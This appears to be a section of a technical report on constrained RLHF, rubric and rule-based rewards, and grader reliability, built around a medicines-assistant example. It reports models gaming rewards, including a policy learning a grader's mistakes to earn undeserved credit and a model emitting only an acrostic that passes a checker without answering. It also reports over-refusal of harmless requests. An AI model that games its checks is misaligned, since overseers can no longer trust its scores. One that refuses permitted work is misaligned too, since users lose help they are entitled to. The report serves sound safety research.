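With both models trained, the policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $d$. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single score by putting a price on cost. Write $J_R(\theta)$ for the policy's average reward and $J_C(\theta)$ for its average cost. Leaving out the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, the problem is

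$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, is how much reward the policy loses for each extra point of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current price, and the second changes the price:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_C(\theta_k)-d\big),$$

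where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the average drops below it. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, the price is 1 and the average cost is two points over the limit, the next price is about 1.08. Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores.

A fixed penalty weight is simpler than an adjustable one, but it worked less well in tests by Dai and colleagues. They tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers with those of the original model. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight.

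### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant model. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

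Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When human judges compared answers side by side, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

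Many of the evaluation prompts were written to provoke harm, so 2.45% isn't an estimate of the violation rate in everyday use. The new prompts and labels in each round contributed to the fall from 53.08%, along with the cost model. In a better test of separation, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round answers and ran ordinary RLHF on those preferences. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

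### From every answer to the average answer

*Safe RLHF* begins with the constraint that an expert would want:

$$C_\psi(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the policy gives.}$$

Dai and colleagues then replace the constraint on every answer with a limit on the average, $J_C(\theta)\le d$, because it is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning that every possible answer is safe. Du and colleagues do the same for much the same reason. SafeDPO keeps the constraint on every answer, at least in its theory.

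Suppose the limit is zero, compliant answers from the medicines assistant cost −1, violations cost +9, and 5% of its answers are violations. The average cost is

$$0.95\times(-1)+0.05\times 9=-0.5,$$

which satisfies the constraint. With these costs, any violation rate up to 10% does.

Training can even push the violation rate up to that maximum. Suppose the reference model violates the constraint in 5% of its answers, and the reward model scores violations two points higher because they sound more decisive. With $\beta=1$ and Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{2-10\lambda}$. At $\lambda=0$, the violation rate would be 28% and the average cost +1.8, so training raises $\lambda$. It settles at about 0.125, where the average cost is exactly zero. This satisfies the constraint, even though the violation rate is now 10%, twice what it was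 before training.

More generally, if compliant answers have an average cost of $-a$ and violations have an average cost of $+b$, limiting the overall average to zero allows a violation rate of up to $a/(a+b)$. This rate rises if compliant answers become more cautious or if the cost model scores violations as milder. With violations at +9, it rises from 10% to 25% if warnings and refusals lower the average cost of compliant answers from −1 to −3. With compliant answers at −1, it rises from 10% to 50% if violations average +1 instead of +9.

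A lower limit helps. With the original costs of −1 and +9, a limit of −0.95 allows a violation rate of only 0.5%. But training changes the costs as well as the violation rate, so nobody can rely on a fixed limit.

The violation rate is also an average over prompts. A 5% rate could mean that the model gives a bad answer 5% of the time on every question, or that it always gives a bad answer on 5% of questions. In the second case, a patient who asks one of those questions will get a bad answer every time, despite the low average.

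Changing the scale of the cost would remove much of the problem. If each violation has a cost of 1 and each compliant answer has a cost of 0, the average cost is the violation rate, and extra caution in other answers cannot offset a violation. Pandit and colleagues' classifier comes close to this because its scores lie between 0 and 1. If its average score is 0.005, at most 1% of answers can score 0.5 or more.

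### Three later repairs

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with the risk that a model meets the limit in training but misses it on new prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for a final test. It trains the policy under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The trained policy then answers the $m$ reserved prompts, and the method computes an upper bound on the average cost,

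$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in the test, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a value from Student's t distribution. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns none. The chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the test mean roughly follows a normal distribution.

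This makes the claim more reliable, but the claim is still only about the average. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, $\delta=0.1$, and costs of −1 for a compliant answer and +9 for a violation. An assistant with a 5% violation rate then has an upper bound of about −0.41 on its average cost. HC-RLHF would approve it, and a larger test would only increase confidence in the approval.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small Qwen model, and no returned model exceeded the limit. They also ran one trial at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts for harmlessness. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, and rated the rest as ties.

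Pandit and colleagues replace the changing price with a fixed one that applies only above the limit. Their policy maximises

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\theta)-d,\;0\big).$$

A large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ prevents a policy from gaining by going far over the limit. Suppose average rewards can differ by at most 10 points and $\lambda$ is 100. A policy whose average violation score was more than 0.1 over the limit would lose more than 10 points, so a policy within the limit would always score higher. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the exact optimum. In their experiments, however, they chose a moderate weight by trial, without using the range of rewards that the bound requires. They say the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because limiting every answer would make training depend on the single worst one.

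Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and found it more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 106 of its answers were rated safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. The human comparison is better evidence, because the jailbreak safety ratings came from the cost model used to train the model.

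*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, requires first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy. For every cost level $z$, the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ may exceed $z$ no more often than the reference policy does:

$$P_{\pi_\theta}(C_\psi>z)\le P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(C_\psi>z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

At $z=0$ this limits the share of answers that the cost model counts as violations. Extra caution in other answers can't compensate for a violation, so the rise from 5% to 10% in the medicines example would break the constraint. But if the reference policy already violates in 5% of answers, the trained policy may too. RAD can also give more weight to the answers with the highest cost scores. In practice it enforces dominance approximately. Several of its versions were more robust than average-cost methods on unfamiliar harmful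 prompts.

| Method | What it limits | Would it allow 5% violations at costs of −1 and +9? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost, with no formal guarantee | Yes |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a chosen confidence | Yes |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average cost, to within a margin at the exact optimum | Yes |
| RAD | The share of answers above each cost level | Only if the reference policy does |

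### The learned score and the true violation rate

All four methods limit the scores of a learned cost model, but none guarantees anything about the share of answers that an expert would call violations.

The two can differ because the cost model misclassifies answers. In the third round of *Safe RLHF*, its classifications matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85.9% of test answers. Suppose a cost model for the medicines assistant had the same error rate, about 14%, on both violating and compliant answers. Among 1,000 answers with five violations, it would flag about four of the violations and about 140 compliant answers, so most of the penalty would fall on compliant answers.

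The cost model's zero point can also be wrong. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the label terms and train the model on harmlessness comparisons alone. Adding five points to every cost would not change that training loss, but it could turn a pass in the final test into a failure. The test controls for sampling error, but not for error in the zero point, which no human label has set.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that Bradley-Terry cost models rank outcomes well but also underestimate the average cost when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, even if training includes safety labels. They studied general safe reinforcement learning, not language models. Suppose 95% of answers cost −1, 4% are mild violations with a true cost of 2, and 1% are severe violations with a true cost of 100. The true average is about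 +0.13, which exceeds a limit of zero. If the cost model ranks everything correctly but gives the severe violations a cost of only 5, the estimated average is −0.82, within the limit.

Li and colleagues address this by requiring the cost of a violation to exceed a positive margin, rather than just zero as in Safe RLHF. This raises the estimated average. But the margin is the same for all violations, so the model can't learn from it how much worse the severe ones are. The severity field in a pharmacist's label could provide that information.

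Expert verdicts on the finished model's answers would measure the violation rate directly. If pharmacists read about 600 randomly sampled answers and found no violations, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate on such questions was below 0.5%. HC-RLHF's final test could use these verdicts instead of cost scores, with a bound suited to yes-or-no data. The finished model would then no longer be tested with the same cost model that guided its training.

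### Constrained versions of DPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and its reinforcement learning stage can be unstable. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the reward and cost models but trains the policy with DPO. Its method, C-DPO, scores each answer as $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $c$ its cost. It then samples new preferences from these scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, runs DPO on the new pairs, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the average cost.

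Suppose a violation has a reward of 3 and a cost of 9, and a compliant answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda=0.1$, the violation scores 2.1 and the compliant answer 1.1, so the violation is chosen about 73% of the time. At $\lambda=0.4$, the scores are −0.6 and 1.4, and the compliant answer is chosen about 88% of the time. The value of $\lambda$ determines how often a pair is swapped, whereas SafeDPO swaps pairs by a fixed rule.

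Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with 2,000 prompts, using learned reward and cost models as judges. With a cost limit of zero, they selected the version trained at $\lambda=0.4$ as the best because its average cost was −0.58 and its reward was higher than that of the version trained at $\lambda=1$. Its costs had a spread of 16.70. If this is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the answers exceeded the limit. The real distribution may have a different shape, but with such a wide spread, an average so close to the limit is a poor guide to how many answers violate it. The version trained at $\lambda=1$ averaged −9.47 with a spread of 12.41, and the same calculation gives about 22%.

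Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO needs only two trained models. It first trains a helpful model, $\pi_r$, with ordinary DPO on helpfulness pairs. It then trains the final policy on harmlessness pairs, using the helpful model to supply the missing reward information. After cancelling terms, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

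This is DPO with the safer answer as the chosen one, the helpful model as the reference model, and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the helpful model. The method repeats this step, updating $\lambda$ each time. Each update requires an estimate of how unsafe the policy's answers are on average, and pairs alone can't provide one because they compare answers without setting a zero point for the scale. Constraint labels on sampled answers could fill that gap.

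The multiplier $\lambda$ is useful even without training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and estimates $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts. In the version that worked best, the model writes several answers to each question and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. The results approached those of methods that retrain the model. Such a system could also enforce the pharmacists' rule more strictly by discarding every answer with a positive cost $c$ and passing the patient to a human if no answers remained.

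### Experts as their own source

Separate models can also keep different groups of labellers apart. Suppose 90 crowdworkers and ten pharmacists compare a warm answer that advises a double dose with a curt, correct one. If 63 of the crowdworkers prefer the warm answer and all ten pharmacists prefer the correct one, the pooled count is 63 to 37 for the warm answer. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns to score that answer higher, even though it violates the constraint. Giving the pharmacists more weight could reverse this result, but the right weight would depend on how many crowdworkers judged each pair.

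Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study how to train on two groups' comparisons without pooling them. They fit a separate reward to each group. The policy maximises the first group's average reward while keeping the second group's average reward, $r_2$, above a minimum. Their motivating example is a protected group of users whose welfare must not fall too low, but they note that the two sources could also be two criteria, such as helpfulness and safety. The medicines team could use crowdworkers as the first group and pharmacists as the second. Both groups may label the same pairs, and their labels may depend on each other in any way.

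Unlike the final test in HC-RLHF, the analysis accounts for errors in estimating the rewards from a limited number of comparisons. But it relies on strong assumptions, including a finite set of possible answers and rewards that are linear in known features of each answer. The guarantee covers an average over a fixed set of prompts, and Latham and Moharrami state that it doesn't apply to individual prompts or answers.

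A minimum also needs a zero point, even when all the comparisons come from experts. Latham and Moharrami offer an alternative that avoids this, which is to require an improvement over the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_2]\ge\Delta_{\min}.$$

The team could require the new assistant to score higher on average than the old one by the pharmacists' standards. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes both averages equally, so it doesn't affect this requirement, and the pharmacists could contribute only comparisons. But the new assistant could be better than the old one and still be unacceptable, so a rule that it must never break still needs labels on single answers.

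The same mathematics extends to several constraints, each with its own penalty weight. A team with several rules would be better served by this than by the single safety score in *Safe RLHF*, under which fewer insults could offset more dosing errors. Each rule's violation rate should be averaged only over the questions to which the rule applies. If one question in a hundred concerns a missed anticoagulant dose, an assistant that gets all of them wrong has a violation rate of only 1% over all questions.

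## Can experts write rules once instead of labelling every answer?

A pharmacist who labels answers one by one applies the same rule thousands of times. She could instead write the rule once and let software apply it to every answer the model samples during training. The software can be a verifier, like the one in Yu's experiment, or a grader, which is a language model that checks whether an answer meets a written rule.

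DeepMind's Sparrow (2022), a dialogue assistant, had written rules but still needed people to apply them. According to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to train a second reward model, which reads a rule together with an answer and detects likely violations. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices become training data for the reward model. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what is harmful, which the pharmacists would rather decide themselves, at least for double doses.

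### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI started from a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, the policy prescribes a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or full compliance. They broke the policy down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A yes-or-no judgement on a proposition has the same form as a constraint label, but a grader supplies it.

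The grader reads the prompt, the answer, the relevant policy and a few worked examples, then outputs "yes" or "no" for each proposition. Its probability of "yes" is used as a feature. Other rules sort combinations of propositions into classes. For example, if the policy calls for a firm refusal, a brief apology with a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is worse, and any forbidden content is worst. The class probabilities are also features, bringing the total to between 18 and 23, depending on the type of response required.

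A weighted sum of these features is then added to the ordinary reward model's score. With $\phi_i(x,y)$ for the features and $w_i$ for their weights, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $r$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the loss is

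$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes. About 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate.

The method needed only a little human work. Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs well enough. The grader's accuracy on these answers rose with model size, from 43.8% for the smallest model to 93.6% for the largest.

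For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human feedback about the same prompts. Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then judged all the trained models' answers without knowing which model produced them.

| Training data | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
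|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, $2ab/(a+b)$, so it penalises unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. Rule Based Rewards' lead over human feedback, 97.1 to 91.7, comes entirely from fewer refusals. The model trained with human safety ratings has a lower F1 than the one with no safety training. For a rule that must never be broken, the safety column matters more, and human feedback did better on it. The gap was wider on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, where an automated check found forbidden content in about 0.2% of answers after human feedback and 4.0% after Rule Based Rewards.

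A reward model can fail to learn what experts intended even when annotators follow their instructions. The first version of the human-feedback model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues had to insert refusals by hand and retrain. A grader avoids this problem because it scores the policy's current answers, so the reward falls as soon as the policy starts to refuse harmless requests. A corrected rule also applies to every later answer, with no old labels to replace.

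### Rubrics written by physicians

Rule Based Rewards uses the same propositions for every request of a given type. Medical questions vary more, and a rubric can be tailored to a single question. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, used these rubrics to grade 3,474 summaries. It reports a median of 12 criteria per question, and about 30% of all criteria describe content that an answer should avoid.

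About 85% of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation. A grader can reuse them for any number of answers to that question, but someone has to write new criteria for each new question. Rule Based Rewards is therefore a better example than HealthBench of writing rules once.

HealthBench also has 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and physicians have checked 29,511 answers against them. On a sample of 3,000, GPT-4.1 as grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians. Unlike the F1 above, macro-F1 averages how well the grader identifies criteria that are met and how well it identifies those that are not. A perfect grader would score 1, and a coin toss at most about 0.5. Physicians don't match one another much better. On 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, macro-F1 was 0.728 between physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 between physicians and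 graders.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them using the rubric, and the model learned to favour the highest-scoring answers. One experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the grader saw when giving a mark from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score after training |
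|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but the physicians' own rubrics did no better than those a language model derived from good answers. Using the model's rubrics could save experts a lot of writing. But the scores measure overall quality, so a model can raise its total while still breaking a rule. In the wider study, one generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics tailored to each question, because it missed question-specific requirements and common mistakes.

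### When other merits pay for a violation

The pharmacists' rule could become one line in a rubric for the patient who forgot last night's tablet.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says when to take the next tablet | +4 |
| Describes signs of bleeding that need urgent help | +3 |
| Suggests a way to remember future doses | +2 |
| Acknowledges the patient's worry | +1 |
| Advises taking two doses at once | −8 |

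Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for the reward. With $g_k=1$ if criterion $k$ is true of the answer and $g_k=0$ if it isn't,

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

An answer earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids. A curt, correct answer that only says when to take the next tablet scores $(4+8)/18$, or about 0.67. A warm, thorough answer that advises a double dose has all four merits and scores $10/18$, or 0.56. An answer that only tells the patient to phone the pharmacy scores $8/18$, or 0.44. Training on these scores would favour the dangerous double-dose answer over the referral, even though advising a double dose is the fault with by far the largest weight.

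Every compliant answer is sure to rank above every violation only if the penalty exceeds the sum of the positive weights, which is 10 here. With a penalty of −11, the referral scores 0.52 and the dangerous answer 0.48, but that margin disappears if someone adds another merit worth two points. Gunjal and colleagues give "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0 and "pitfalls", the mistakes to avoid, a weight of 0.9, so in their weighted-sum version one essential merit is enough to offset one pitfall. Rule Based Rewards has the same weakness, because a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the penalty.

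A veto removes the trade. If $Q$ is the share of the positive points that an answer earns, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{veto}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the answer breaks a constraint},\\ Q & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The dangerous answer now scores −1, the referral 0, and the curt, correct answer 0.4. Adding merits to the rubric can't change that order. A team that wants to keep the severity field could use −1 for mild violations and −3 for serious ones.

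Larger penalties can make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Mu and colleagues set their weights by hand at ten times the base size, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human feedback and refused fewer harmless requests. But hand-set weights generally led to more of these refusals than fitted weights did.

### Violations that graders miss

A veto works only on violations the grader detects. Suppose the grader misses a share $m$ of answers that advise a double dose. The warm, dangerous answer scores 1 when the grader misses the violation and −1 when the grader catches it, for an average of $2m-1$. That average is higher than the referral's score if $m$ is above 50%, and higher than the curt, correct answer's score if $m$ is above 70%.

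A grader can miss many of the violations that human raters find. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gave seven models research briefs with constraints such as a budget, then asked them over six turns to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. Human raters and a grader checked the same 486 constraints in the resulting proposals. The humans marked 61 as not satisfied (12.6%), and the grader marked 26 (5.3%). The humans found 27 outright violations, while the grader found none.

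The human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals, and the published grader scores flagged five of those 30. At that miss rate of 83%, the dangerous answer in the veto example would average about 0.67 and win easily. The raters may not have been experts in each field, but Kruthof wrote the constraints so that a reader could check them from the text alone. The grader also had to give each long proposal an overall mark from 0 to 4, which is harder than answering one narrow question about a short reply.

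Results from customer-service dialogues are more encouraging, at least for strong graders. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 dialogues for airlines, health care and insurance. To create a violation, they secretly gave the simulated agent an altered guideline. The labels therefore come from the simulation, and no expert checked each one. They kept only alterations that an earlier language-model judge had failed to notice. A grader then had to name the guideline that applied to each of the agent's turns and decide whether the agent had broken it.

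| Grader | Violations detected, by industry | Dialogues with every turn judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15–27% | 0–3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 1,400 examples | 87–89% | 39–51% |

GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, missed most violations. The last row is good news for a small team, because a cheap model trained only on airline dialogues became a capable grader and also graded the other two industries well. Those examples came from the same simulation, though, so the result doesn't show how well the model would recognise violations that arise naturally.

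Yang and colleagues reviewed violations that GPT-5 missed as a grader. In 70% of them, it had matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline. In others, it accepted something similar to the required action, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a human. A rubric with a single question about double doses avoids the matching problem, but a grader could still accept something similar to what the rubric requires.

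Reward models did much worse. The best of the nine tested detected only about half of the violations. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on single-turn preferences prepared these models poorly for long dialogues. For the four that output a plain score, a simpler possible reason is that the test treated a negative score as a violation, even though preference training leaves the zero point arbitrary.

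### Training against the grader's mistakes

A grader's miss rate can rise during training, because the policy can learn which mistakes the grader makes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical questions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and asked three stronger language models whether the answers met them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

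All the criteria in this experiment described things a good answer does, so the figures measure undeserved credit, and the results might differ for missed violations. The three checkers were also language models, though they agreed with human graders fairly well (macro-F1 of about 0.80). The grader made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something merely related. A criterion such as "Warns against doubling the dose and says when to take the next tablet" would make the first mistake more likely, so it should be split into two.

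A better grader can't enforce a rule that isn't in the rubric. Even in the runs with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and an extra false sentence didn't lower the score unless a criterion covered it.

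### A company's comparison of DPO with a verifier

Pleasant wording doesn't affect a program that checks for violations, but a policy can exploit the program too. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian-language model that serves more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. Failures to follow instructions or formats made up 37.9% of the model's errors. To correct them, the team began with 54 handwritten constraints, such as length limits or required words. Language models expanded these into 43,000 constraints and wrote programs to check them.

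DPO on this data made an eight-billion-parameter test model's answers about 1.5 times longer and did not improve constraint following. Under strict scoring, the model followed 76.5% of individual instructions before DPO and 75.0% after it. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that preference training encourages long answers without reliably teaching compliance. DPO may still work for constraints, since Yu's agent learned from it when every rejected example contained a verified violation.

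The team then switched to reinforcement learning, using the programs' results as the reward. Scores rose quickly, but the answers got shorter. In one example, the instructions required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample would be expected to have allergies. The model wrote only the seven letters, one per line, which passed the check but didn't answer the question.

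The remedy was to reward quality as well, but only in answers that pass. Write $V$ for the verifier's reward, $S$ for a reward model's score and $\alpha$ for the average score of eight answers by a larger model to the same prompt. The final reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

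An answer that fails every check gets no bonus, however well written it is, so the checks come close to a veto. But an answer that passes only some checks can still get the bonus. If $V$ is the share of checks passed, a polished answer that keeps one of two constraints scores 1.5, while a clumsy one that keeps both scores 0.5. The pharmacists would need the bonus to depend on passing every check. With this reward, the test model followed 80.2% of individual instructions, compared with 78.6% for the original model before any of the company's training.

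### Which constraints suit which checker

A verifier suits constraints that depend on something a program can read directly, such as a refill order above a set quantity, a drug name on a forbidden list or a missing emergency number. Many constraints can't be checked this way. Kruthof could write programs for 44% of the constraints in the research briefs, and only about a third of the real requests that Tsymboi and colleagues sampled yielded checks reliable enough for their benchmark. For the pharmacists, a program that searches for "two tablets" would wrongly flag correct answers for patients who are prescribed two, and it would miss a dangerous answer that says "make up for the one you missed".

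The missed-dose rule suits a grader because a careful reader can spot a violation from the meaning of the text. The grader should get one narrow question at a time, because Mu and colleagues found that language models judge specific propositions more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once. Vaguer qualities are harder to grade. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on refusals to people in crisis, with criteria that included psychological grounding and relevance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57 and 0.61 between the best grader and two human raters. Barmina and colleagues use that grader to compare models but don't claim that it is as reliable as a person.

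Before training, the pharmacists should test the grader on answers they have labelled themselves, including plenty of violations written for the test. Overall agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. In Kruthof's study, programs and a grader agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 judgments, but kappa was only 0.16, which implies that chance alone would have produced almost 96% agreement. The number of missed violations is more informative. If the grader catches all of 60 varied violations, the team can say with 95% confidence that the grader misses fewer than 5% of violations like them.

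Some constraints still need an expert to judge each case. Whether a patient with kidney disease who also takes another medicine may take a late dose depends on her records and on clinical judgment, and no short rule covers every combination. Harms that nobody thought to write a rule about also need an expert's judgment. A grader can pass doubtful answers to a pharmacist, but the pharmacist also needs to read a random sample of the answers the grader approved, because they include the violations it missed.

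## How far do experts agree on what counts as a violation?

The methods described so far assume the expert's label is correct. If two pharmacists would label the same answer differently, a cost model trained on labels from both learns a mixture of their views.

A study from psychiatry suggests that the problem can be severe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages varied in how serious the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising on examples. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which answer, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors,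 for 8,640 ratings in all.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Jafari and colleagues report two statistics. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The other two terms are the variation due to some raters being stricter than others and the remaining variation. An ICC of 1 means the raters gave identical scores, and researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor.

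Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among ratings of the same answer, $D_o$, with the disagreement that would result from pairing ratings at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a common rule is to draw no conclusions from data below 0.67.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean score, rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
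| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

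Over all factors, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC to 0.525. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent reliability, would take nine psychiatrists, and 32 for the boundaries factor. Even then, the average would only be a stable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion.

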